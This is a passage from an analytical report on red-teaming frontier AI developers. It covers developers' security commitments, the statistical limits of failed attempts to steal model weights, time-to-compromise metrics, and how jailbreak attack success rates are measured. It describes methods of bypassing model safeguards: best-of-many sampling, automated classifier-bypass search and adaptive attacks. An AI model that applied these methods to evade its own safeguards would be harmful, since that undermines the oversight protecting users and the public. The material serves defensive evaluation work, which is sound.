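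Every other weakness needs an owner, a deadline and a retest. In the retest, testers should repeat their original steps and also try close variants, because a hurried fix may block one route and leave a similar one open. Sinha and colleagues think AI red-teaming is weak on this kind of follow-up. In conventional cybersecurity, the host and the red team have duties to each other, and the host has to tell the testers what happens to their findings. AI red teams often have no such explicit arrangement.

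### What developers have promised, and what the law requires

RAND's 2024 study recommended that developers hire advanced outside teams to simulate the attackers they face. Anthropic's promises about red-teaming have become looser with each major version of its policy. The first version, from September 2023, called for a dedicated security red team with ongoing access to design and code, close to what RAND recommends for SL3.

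The second version, from October 2024, replaced this with a clause on audits. Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security, and expected them to include "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing with expert red-teamers". The clause required well-known experts who had done well in competitions, but it didn't set the attackers' budget, duration or objective, or define what result would count as a failure.

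The third version, which took effect in February 2026, has no such clause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, calls the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy mentions red-teaming as a way to assess jailbreaks, and for the weights it refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls".

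The new policy does provide for other checks:

- Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report that has to discuss how effective its protections are, including those around the weights.
- Outsiders must review the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and if important parts are blacked out. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, but they don't need any in breaking into networks.
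- About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic could pass all of these checks without anyone having tried to steal a decoy.

Outside critics have objected to the change more broadly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company now promises to make good arguments for its decisions and also decides which arguments are good. Anthropic's objection to rigid lists is reasonable for controls, because a control that made sense in 2023 may be a waste of money three years later. It is a weaker reason for dropping a testing clause, since a promise to let experts attack the defences doesn't tie the company to any particular defence.

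Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them adversarially and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't explicitly require providers to test that security by attacking it. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. The code lists independent security reviews and red-teaming among the ways to check the defences, but lets companies substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

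California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require an audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### What an auditor could add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to examine leading AI companies much as accountants examine their books. They count model theft among the risks to audit. They point out that companies already share secrets with penetration testers under strict terms, so confidentiality is not a good reason to keep auditors out.

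A red team tests whether it can reach the decoy, while an auditor can check whether the company hired a capable team, gave it enough time, excluded the weakest systems from the test or failed to fix the problems found last year. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can now heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, and they want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

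They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. So for now, even an audited exercise would depend partly on the company's honesty about its own network.

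Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The same rule would suit a red-team report. If a company opens a new data centre in March, an exercise from January can't show that the weights stored there are safe.

### What developers have published

Very little is public about how these exercises turn out. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic says it used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls, and that outside auditors made important suggestions about an early design. It also says it will keep hiring "world-class" penetration testers. It doesn't say how large the teams were, how long they had, where they started or how far they got. The appendix on weight security in its February 2026 risk report describes ten controls, such as hardware login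 keys and limits on outgoing data, but doesn't describe any attempt to defeat them. Other leading developers don't seem to have published a full result either.

Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a successful exercise would help thieves. But disclosing the attacker profile, the duration, the starting position and the furthest point reached would tell outsiders a good deal, and would be of little use to thieves once the company had fixed the weaknesses.

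Anthropic has published a result of this sort, though for a different target. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a list of public goals, describes an automated system that looks for ways past the classifiers that block bioweapon requests. The company compared the system with the people in its bug-bounty programme, using eight test questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic set and judged the test itself, but it did disclose what it compared.

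The roadmap has nothing similar for the weights. Its main security goal is to complete most of a list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic has also built prototypes of the isolated working environments it might need against the strongest attackers. It used them mostly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and put little work into the physical security that would go with it.

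### The case for a common specification

In July 2026 a group from RAND, several companies and the Hoover Institution published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the whole field. They asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to score possible projects at a workshop, and seven more to judge how difficult each would be. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, a measure that combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing, but it wasn't in the top ten for importance alone. The experts apparently saw it as a low-effort, neglected improvement and thought other projects mattered more.

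The ranking deserves some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI laboratories, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The company's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this and say that the recommendation could expand Irregular's market. RAND told its independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them to look for signs of bias. The case for a specification doesn't depend much on the ranking, because a claim to have been red-teamed can still describe almost any kind of test.

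Gekker and colleagues want the exercises to be "adversary-calibrated" and to cover both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. A specification would have to address the team, its resources and permissions, repairs, and accountability.

The team needs people who can break into networks and buildings, and people who know how a laboratory trains and serves its models. Few firms have both. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that developers share a red team, which would spread the cost and give smaller companies access to better testers. The testers would also learn which weaknesses recur across the industry. But they would know the secrets of several competitors, which would make them attractive targets for spy agencies.

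The testers' resources are harder to specify. A large developer can afford to imitate one of RAND's crime syndicates (OC3), but hardly anyone will pay to test regularly with the 100 specialists of a routine state operation (OC4). The specification could allow substitutes for some of that effort. For example, testers could receive the design documents on the first day instead of spending months working out the design, and leg-ups could save more time. Somebody would still have to estimate how much state effort each substitute replaces.

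The permissions should list every route that was closed to the testers, so readers can see what the exercise left out. The specification could set deadlines for repairs and require a retest before the company may call a weakness fixed. Accountability mostly means sending the report to someone who can't easily suppress it, such as the board or a regulator.

### Why a failed theft proves less than a successful one

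If the red team gets the decoy out even once, it has proved that there is a usable path to the weights, provided the testers had no help that the attacker they were imitating would lack. If the team fails, either there is no such path or the team missed it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised this doubt when it listed as an open question whether red teams can find most serious vulnerabilities or whether there are too many places to attack.

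Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how likely a company is to have a path to its model weights after a red team fails to break in. Suppose there are 100 companies, and 50 of them have a path that the chosen attacker could use. A red team that finds an existing path 60 percent of the time breaks into 30 of these companies and fails at the other 20. It also fails at the 50 companies that have no path. Of the 70 companies where it fails, 20 have a path. A failed exercise therefore lowers a company's estimated chance of having a path from 50 percent to 20/70, or about 29 percent.

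Suppose 50 out of 100 companies have a path to their model weights that an attacker could use, and a weak red team finds an existing path only 20 percent of the time. The team breaks into ten companies and fails at the other 90, of which 40 have a path it missed. A company where the team fails therefore still has a 40/90, or 44 percent, chance of having a path. That chance was 50 percent before the exercise, so the company has learned little from the exercise it paid for.

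In general, if π is the chance of a path before the exercise and *d* is the team's detection rate (how often it finds a path that exists), then:

*P*(path after a failed exercise) = π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*)

| Chance of a path beforehand | After failure, *d* = 20% | After failure, *d* = 60% | After failure, *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 78% | 47% |

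The bottom row probably fits the most capable states, which RAND in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026 both thought developers could not defend against. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure that a path to the weights exists should still put the chance at about 50 percent after an excellent team has failed to find one.

Repeating the exercise helps only if each team has its own chance of finding what the others missed. If the chance that a path to the weights exists starts at 50 percent, and each team has a 60 percent chance of finding such a path, then four failures by separate teams lower the chance that one exists to about 2.5 percent. With a detection rate of 20 percent, 14 failures are needed to lower it below 5 percent. If all the teams use the same tools and overlook the same supplier, the later failures add almost no evidence.

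In the example, the strong team fails at 70 companies and the weak one at 90, so a developer that wants to announce a failed attack has an incentive to hire the weak team. Outsiders who can't tell which kind of team it hired should suspect the weak one slightly more after hearing that the attack failed. If they thought both kinds equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was the weak one rises from 50 to 56 percent.

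If testers steal the weights and the company then fixes the path they used, it still has more reason to expect other holes than a company whose testers failed. The company that lost its weights had left at least one hole open before the exercise, and may have left others.

### How anyone could know the detection rate

So the value of a failed exercise depends on *d*, which doesn't appear in the log. The time a team spent without success gives some indication of *d*, but a team can spend a long time looking in the wrong places.

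One way to estimate *d* is to plant flaws, as software engineers have long done by adding known errors to a program and counting how many the testers catch. In a weights exercise, the control team could plant ten weaknesses along routes that lead only to the decoy, and remove them afterwards. If the testers find six, the estimate of *d* is 60 percent.

Ten flaws is a small sample, though. Finding six of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 30 to 80 percent. If the company had put the chance that a path exists at 50 percent, an exercise that found no path would lower it to between 17 and 41 percent. The measured rate is also likely to be too high, because the control team can plant only the kinds of weakness it knows about, and testers are probably better at finding these than kinds nobody has thought of.

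A theft also usually takes more than one weakness. If a team finds each flaw 60 percent of the time, and a path to the weights requires three flaws, the team will find all three about 22 percent of the time, assuming the finds are independent. A team that finds many individual flaws can therefore complete thefts about as rarely as the weak team in the example.

The other approach is to compare the findings of independent teams, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If the first team finds eight weaknesses and the second finds six, with four in common, the first team found four of the second team's six, a detection rate of about 67 percent. The second team found four of the first team's eight, or 50 percent. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 weaknesses. The teams found ten different ones between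 them, so about two remain undiscovered.

This avoids having to plant anything, but it works only if the teams search independently. Both will tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes them look more thorough than they are. Two teams from the same firm, with the same training and software, might have nearly identical findings and miss the same weakness.

Anthropic's comparison of its automated system with the bounty hunters is useful because the two searched so differently. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the bounty programme as having hundreds of participants, yet the system found stronger attacks in nearly every case. This shows that hundreds of motivated people can miss better attacks. It doesn't give a detection rate, because Anthropic compared the best attacks and didn't count how many each side missed. A developer could run the same kind of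 comparison with two separate teams and a decoy file. It would learn only how often the teams find paths within their own reach, and a state may have paths that neither team could use.

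## Timed attacks: what the clock measures

The log of an exercise records when each step happened, so a company can also measure how long the attack took. Time to compromise is the time an attacker spends working, from starting the attack to reaching the goal. The main result of a timed attack exercise is either this time or whether the team succeeded before a deadline.

Time has practical advantages as a unit. Clem, Mateski and colleagues (2008), in *Red Team Metrics*, a training course from Sandia National Laboratories, repeat Andrew Jaquith's advice that a good metric is cheap to gather, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and has a unit such as hours or dollars. Most red-team results don't meet this standard. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, found that research on red-teaming and penetration testing lists weaknesses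 but doesn't quantify security. Times are easier to compare than these lists, since a list of 14 weaknesses isn't necessarily worse than a list of nine.

A company can also compare the attacker's time with its own response time, as in path analysis. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends measuring how long defenders take after the first intrusion to detect, contain and evict the red team.

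The hours spent on an attack can also be used to estimate its cost. If four specialists, each paid $1,000 a day, need 60 working days to reach the weights, the attack costs about $240,000 in wages. That is far more than the $10,000 budget of RAND's lone professional (OC2), but well within the $1 million budget of its crime syndicate (OC3).

### A safe that lasts 15 minutes

For decades, safe makers have sold safes rated by how long they resist a break-in. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes under the standard UL 687. A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of work with tools, and a TL-30 safe has withstood 30. According to Bellevue University's material on security management, such ratings combine construction requirements, which set minimum specifications, with performance requirements, which set how long the safe must hold out.

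The minutes are meaningful because the standard fixes most of the other conditions:

- **Tools:** For TL-15, the testers may use hand tools, lock-picking tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. For TL-30, they may also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. Cutting torches and explosives belong to other ratings.
- **Knowledge:** The testers know how the manufacturer built the safe, so they can choose the weakest spot.
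- **Goal:** They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches through the door or front face.
- **Clock:** Only net working time counts. The clock stops while the testers rest or change a drill bit, so a 30-minute test can take much longer than half an hour.

The basic TL-15 and TL-30 ratings cover only the door and the front of the safe. A rating for all six sides has "X6" added to its name. The back wall of an ordinary TL-30 safe therefore had to meet construction requirements but never had to last 30 minutes in a test. Sandia National Laboratories' *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008) similarly advises red teams to time how long it takes to pick the front-door lock and also to record that the back door has no lock.

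Safes are easier to rate than networks. A manufacturer makes many copies of the same model, so UL can wreck one and apply the result to the rest, whose steel stays the same after the test. Each company's network is different and constantly changing, and a newly published flaw can cut the time an attacker needs from months to minutes.

### DARPA puts red teams on the clock

Counting successes is a poor way to compare systems if the attackers nearly always win. Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself* describes a red team that had beaten all 35 systems it attacked, in operations lasting from a week to five months. The success rate was the same for the best and worst systems, but the time and effort needed to beat them could still differ.

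Around 2000, researchers funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to measure that difference. Schudel and Wood (2000), in *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance*, proposed that the effort an attacker needs can be measured and used to compare the strengths of complex systems. Levin (2003), in *Lessons Learned in Using Live Red Teams in IA Experiments*, reports that two DARPA programmes had included more than a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams since April 1999.

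Kewley and Bouchard (2001), in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary*, tested whether automatic responses could stop an attack already under way. In most cases, the attackers ran the attack first against defences that could only prevent and detect it, and then again with automatic responses switched on. The responses improved security, and the order of the runs makes this result a little stronger, because the attackers had already practised when they faced the responses.

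Webber, Pal and colleagues (2003), in *Applications That Participate in Their Own Defense (APOD)*, published actual attack times. Their software keeps an application running during an attack by replacing damaged parts and cutting off suspicious machines. They used it to protect a system that delivered images to users. The attackers, from Sandia, started with full administrator rights on one machine and knew how the defence worked, though not necessarily its exact settings. Their main goal was to stop image delivery so completely that someone would have to repair the system by hand.

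Live attacks that reached this goal took 44.4 minutes on average, and scripted ones took 18.8 minutes. Webber and colleagues put the time for an undefended system at essentially zero, since an attacker starting from the same position would only need to kill one process. The protection slowed image delivery by about 5 percent in the first of their two experiments and 24 percent in the second.

The 44.4-minute average is much less reliable than the safe's rating it resembles, partly because it leaves out every failed attack. Suppose a team makes ten attempts. Seven succeed after 40 minutes each, and the team abandons the other three after two hours each. The successful attacks average 40 minutes. But the team spent 640 minutes attacking, so if the success rate is constant over time, the better estimate is 640/7, or about 91 minutes per success.

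In the second experiment, about three quarters of the 26 runs reached the goal, but Webber and colleagues found that all the successful attacks were of two types. The attackers either faked network addresses to trick the defence into shutting down its own machines or flooded the application with connections. The success rate could therefore have reflected only one or two underlying flaws, and repairing those might have changed most of the results.

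The comparison with an undefended system is also incomplete, because the team didn't run matched attacks on both versions. The planners thought the attacks would be too different to compare easily, since most attacks on the protected version exploited its own defences. The figure of zero is a sensible judgement about a system with an obvious weak point, but the team didn't measure it the way it measured the 44.4 minutes.

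In one run, images kept arriving at nearly normal speed until the system failed after about 53 minutes. That is good for users, but an administrator watching only delivery speed would have had no warning, so the extra time would have helped only if another alarm had gone off.

### The trouble with specifying hours

Another DARPA project required its system to prevent 95 percent of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours, according to *Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security* (Sanders, 2007). The system also had to keep all its critical functions going under sustained attack by a top-class red team with three months to plan. Like the safe standard, these requirements specify how long the defence must last and include some description of the attackers.

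To be 95 percent confident from testing alone that the true rate of prevention is at least 95 percent, a buyer would need to see 59 independent attacks of up to 12 hours each all fail. If the true rate were exactly 95 percent, that would happen only about 5 percent of the time. If one attack succeeded, the buyer would need to run more than 59.

Sanders considers red-team samples too small to quantify security. His project instead built a probabilistic model to explore how the system would perform if attackers discovered vulnerabilities faster or slower. This shows which parts of a design matter most. But the model does not estimate how fast real attackers would find vulnerabilities, because that rate is an input for which the team chose a range of values.

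Adversary work factor never became a common standard. Bodeau and Graubart (2013), in *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, judged an early version, red-team work factor, too vague for good comparisons. They found the concept of adversary work factor appealing but noted that few people had used it. Experiments assumed different environments, so their results were hard to compare or combine. Network tests had no agreed equivalent of the tools, goal and timing rules in the safe standard.

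### Students, a formula and 260,000 computers

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, used data from experiments in which students attacked a university computer system with permission. The students reported how long they worked, so the researchers could study how breaches were spread over that time.

"A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior" (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, they know too little to succeed often. In the standard attack phase, they work through known methods, and breaches are more frequent. When those methods run out, they have to invent new attacks in the innovative phase, and success becomes rare again.

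In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which is the pattern a constant success rate produces. At a constant rate, an attacker who has failed for ten hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started.

The exponential fit doesn't extend to the innovative phase. This is a serious limitation for model weights, because a well-run company will already have closed the standard holes. The experiment also recorded a class of students breaching an ordinary university system, so it could not show how long professionals would take to reach one closely guarded file.

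McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, calculated how long it would take to compromise a system without using any attackers. Their model combines three processes: the attacker already has a working tool for a known vulnerability, knows of a vulnerability but has no tool for it, or has to find a new one. The expected time depends on the attacker's skill and on how many known vulnerabilities the attacker can see.

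The model was applied to an industrial control system before and after security improvements that removed 86 percent of the system's vulnerabilities. But the component on the most important attack path lost only 42 percent of its vulnerabilities, and its estimated time to compromise rose by only 13 to 30 percent. This suggests that counting repairs can overstate how much harder a system has become to attack. The percentages are model estimates, however, and no timed attacks confirm them.

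In *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues note that models of this kind often rely on expert judgement. They want to collect data from hacking contests on closed networks, where researchers can observe the whole attack. They also propose using the inverse of the time to compromise as a measure of likelihood. If the average time is ten days, its inverse is a rate of 10 percent a day. If that rate is constant, the chance of success within ten days is 63 percent, because some attackers take longer than average.

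The reviewed class contests lasted from two hours to about three weeks. They could provide many short measurements, but little evidence about campaigns that last months.

Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) used far more data, covering all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A Pareto distribution fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion better than an exponential distribution did, and a log-normal distribution was the better fit for the time between intrusions. Later intrusions on the same computer also tended to come faster than earlier ones.

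With a Pareto distribution, the rate of first intrusions falls over time. This can happen even if no individual computer becomes safer. Suppose half the computers in a company have careless users and half have careful ones, and each group has its own constant rate of intrusion. Attackers will break into most of the careless users' computers early. The computers still untouched after a year will mostly belong to careful users, so their average rate of intrusion will be lower even though nobody's habits have changed.

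Holm's study shows that it is unwise to assume a constant rate across a large, mixed population. But it includes only detected intrusions, and Di Tizio and colleagues quote R. Clayton's remark that such data may reflect "dim attackers getting caught instead of smart attackers getting through". The study also doesn't show how many attackers there were, when each began, or how many hours they worked.

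### What a month of failure rules out

A constant rate is still a good starting point for working out what a failed test proves. Suppose *n* teams attack for *T* days each, independently, and none reaches the weights. If each team has the same success rate λ per day, then:

*P*(all teams fail) = e^(−λ*nT*)

To find a 95 percent upper bound on λ, set this probability to 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, the result is:

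λ ≤ 3/(*nT*) per day

If four teams each fail for 30 days, they have spent 120 team-days on the attack, and the upper bound on a team's chance of success is 3/120, or 2.5 percent a day. At that rate, a single team working for a year would have a 99.99 percent chance of success.

| Failed attacks | Upper bound on daily rate | Chance of success in 30 days at that rate | Chance of success in a year at that rate |
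|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team for 30 days | 10% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 4 teams for 30 days | 2.5% | 53% | 99.99% |
| 4 teams for 12 weeks | 0.9% | 23% | 96% |
| 4 teams for a year | 0.2% | 6% | 53% |
| 28 teams for a year | 0.03% | 0.9% | 10% |

To show that a team has at most a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a year, a company needs about 28 team-years of failed attacks. That would take four teams seven years, and by then the company would have replaced most of what they were attacking.

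The upper bound is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero if no path exists. A less pessimistic estimate is the rate at which four teams would have had a 50 percent chance of all failing for 30 days. That rate is about 0.6 percent a day, and an attacker with a year would still succeed 88 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the detection rate *d*, the chance that a team finds a path that exists. With a constant success rate:

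*d* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

A team that finds an existing path 60 percent of the time in 12 weeks would find it 98 percent of the time in a year. So a detection rate means little unless the report also gives the length of the test. An attacker who is no more skilled than the testers but has more time could have a much better chance of finding the path.

### When attackers learn

The formula 3/(*nT*) gives the same value for 120 teams working for one day as for one team working for 120 days, but the 120 teams would probably spend most of their day reading documentation.

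A simple way to allow for this is to replace λ*T* with a quantity proportional to *T*^*k*. If *k* is 1, the success rate is constant. If *k* is 2, it rises steadily as the attackers learn. If *k* is 0.5, it falls, perhaps because the attackers try their best ideas first. The table shows how many 30-day test attacks would have to fail before a company could put an upper limit of 10 percent on the chance of a successful year-long attack.

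| How the success rate changes | 30-day failures needed | Team-years of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.5) | About 100 | About 8 |
| Stays constant (*k* = 1) | About 350 | About 28 |
| Rises (*k* = 2) | About 4,200 | About 350 |

If the tests last a whole year, 28 teams are enough in all three cases, because nobody has to guess how the rate changes after the test ends. Long tests are therefore more informative than short ones when attackers learn. In the extreme case where every team needs 60 days just to understand the network, no number of failed 30-day tests would be evidence about a year-long attack.

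In the first APOD experiment, the Sandia attackers tried a three-stage attack that worked in only one of three attempts. They suspected that the defence was recovering before the last stage took effect, so they swapped the last two stages. The new version worked in 11 of 18 attempts. Three attempts are too few to show how much the change helped, but a team that had to stop after those three would have reported a much stronger defence.

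Jonsson and Olovsson's three phases suggest that the rate of successful attacks may rise and then fall. A short test may end during the learning phase and miss attacks that would soon have worked. A longer test may end just as the team runs out of known methods and has to start inventing new ones. The company cannot safely extend the measured rate to a full year in either case.

### Waiting for a lucky event

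Some attacks depend on an event the attackers can't bring about, such as the discovery of a flaw in a supplier's software. Suppose such a flaw appears twice a year on average and any prepared attacker can get in before the company repairs it. The chance that none appears during a 30-day test is 85 percent, but an attacker who waits a year has an 86 percent chance of at least one opportunity.

Adding teams doesn't help if they test in the same month, because they are all waiting for the same event. If four teams fail in that month, their tests together provide only 30 days of evidence about how often such flaws appear. The upper bound is therefore 3/30, or 10 percent a day, rather than the 2.5 percent the formula gives for four independent teams. Spreading the four tests over different parts of the year lowers the chance that all of them miss a flaw from 85 to about 52 percent.

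The organisers could also give the testers a simulated flaw on the first day. This would show how well the other defences work against an attacker who gets lucky, but the organisers would still have to estimate separately how often attackers get that lucky.

### Calendar time and working time

An attacker who waits months for a flaw may need only a few hours to use it. Evaluators then can't reliably judge the attack's cost from calendar time, or how long the company has to detect the intruder from working time. An intruder who is already inside but works only an hour a week to avoid attention takes a year to do 52 hours of work. The wages are small, but the defenders have a year to detect the intruder.

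UL's clock counts only the time testers spend working on the safe, which is useful for comparing safes. A security manager who wants to know whether guards will arrive in time also has to count the pauses. In an attack on a network, working time and total elapsed time can differ by months, so a report on a timed attack should give both. Sandia's *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* treats stealth and speed as part of an attacker's commitment. Testers in a hurry may be easier to detect than a thief with plenty of time, which would make the defenders look more alert than they are.

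### Preparation, reuse and parallel attacks

The measured length of an attack can depend as much on when the clock starts as on when it stops. Sandia National Laboratories separates the resources needed to discover an attack, develop it and carry it out. In the first APOD experiment, the attackers met the defenders in mid-December 2001 to discuss how the software worked and how to attack it, and the attacks began in early February. The 44.4-minute average for live attacks excludes the weeks between that meeting and the first attacks.

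It also leaves out some of the benefit of the defence. Webber and colleagues report that the defence forced the attackers to do more research and spend more time developing their tools. If the clock started with the final attack, a defence that added a month of preparation but no time to the attack itself would appear useless.

However, attackers can do much of their preparation on their own computers, where the victim has no sensors. This preparation makes the attack more expensive but gives the victim no chance to raise an alarm. The clock should therefore start with the first research if the aim is to estimate the price of an attack, but only when the attackers first access the company's systems if the aim is to estimate the time available for detection.

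Reusing a tool also reduces the preparation time per theft. Suppose a group spends 60 days developing a tool and then needs two days to use it against each company. The first theft takes 62 days of work. If the tool works at six companies, the average falls to 12 days per theft, and the sixth company delays the group by only two days. The gap between APOD's live and scripted attacks, 44.4 minutes against 18.8, is consistent with this, although the two sets included different attacks.

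Attackers can also shorten the calendar time by working in parallel. If one team needs 100 days on average and has a constant success rate, ten such teams working independently will need about ten days on average for the first success. The total is still about 100 team-days, so the attack costs roughly the same, but the defenders have a tenth of the time. Software makes this easier because attackers can run as many copies as they can pay for. Working in parallel helps much less when each step depends on the one before, and it doesn't help while all the teams are waiting for the same flaw to appear.

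## Red-teaming the model's own safeguards

A single attack on a running model takes seconds and costs very little, so testers can make thousands of attempts and count the successes. Their main result is therefore usually an attack success rate rather than the time taken to succeed.

### What the rate counts

To produce such a rate, testers need a set of harmful goals, such as getting help with a phishing website, and a set of attacks, which are ways of presenting each goal that are meant to get the model to comply. They also need a judge to decide whether each answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, but is often another language model because there are too many answers for people to read.

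The same test can yield quite different attack success rates, depending on whether testers count attempts or goals. Suppose they try ten attacks on each of 100 goals, and the judge counts 20 of the 1,000 answers as successes, spread over 15 goals. The testers could report an attack success rate of 2 percent, counting attempts, or 15 percent, counting goals.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of what would happen in a wider population, like the survival rate in a medical trial. They found well-known jailbreak studies making a mistake much like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

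The goals on a jailbreak test's list are a sample of all the harmful requests that the testers want to draw conclusions about. The testers also have to state exactly what counts as success, what the attackers know and how many tries they get. If two tests differ in any of these, their success rates estimate different things.

The sample of test requests can also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models in that study complied with 31 to 52 percent of them. But many were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that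 category, but OpenAI might not object to most of the answers it counted as successes.

### The best of 392 answers

Another study compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The first succeeded on 89 percent of requests and the second on 31 percent, but these rates are not directly comparable. The first method collected 392 answers to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the second produced only one. If every request were equally hard, a method that works on 0.6 percent of answers would succeed on 89 percent of requests with 392 tries at each.

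Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They gave a small version of Llama 2 each of the 160 requests 50 times, without any jailbreak, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was judged a success. The success rate was 83 percent. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 percent on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and many of the others had scored below 60 percent. The studies used slightly different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition could account for most of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

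### When the judge is wrong

Judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. For example, two automated judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's style of safe response as compliance, which rarely happened with other models.

If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report:

Reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

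Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally unsafe and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's answers correctly, but the reported rates differ by 14 percentage points. The counts below, for 100 answers from each model, follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
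| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

False alarms inflate the measured rate of harmful answers most when the true rate is low. If a model gives harmful answers 0.2 percent of the time, and a judge catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 1.2 percent, six times the true rate. People can reread the flagged answers to remove the false alarms, but this doesn't recover the harmful answers that the judge missed.

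### A thousand attempts

It is reasonable to count the best of many tries if the report gives the number of tries, because a real attacker can also try again. If an attack has a 0.2 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,000 ≈ 0.86

If attempts are independent, a safeguard that stops 99.8 percent of them has about an 86 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The chance reaches 50 percent after about 350 attempts.

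The true figure will be lower if some goals are much harder than others. Suppose a tenth of the goals have a 2 percent chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.2 percent, but 1,000 attempts at each goal will achieve nearly all of that tenth and none of the rest. An attacker with one particular goal then has about a 10 percent chance of achieving it.

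The Llama 2 experiments show why it matters how successes are spread across requests. At most settings, about 20 percent of single answers were successes, however random the answers were. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

A developer can also close the attacker's account. If it does so after 50 attempts, each with a 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeded is below 10 percent. Attackers can respond by using more accounts. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in July 2026, or about four each.

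Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees which attempts came closest can improve the next ones. If the chance of success rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 percent over the 1,000 attempts, at least one success is more than 99 percent likely. An attack that has worked for one goal may also work for many others, so the attacker's next goal can be far easier to achieve than the first.

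### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Many developers of defences test them with a fixed list of attacks, often prompts that worked on older models. Testers using such a list don't adjust the attacks when they fail. An adaptive attack is one that testers design or adjust for the particular defence.

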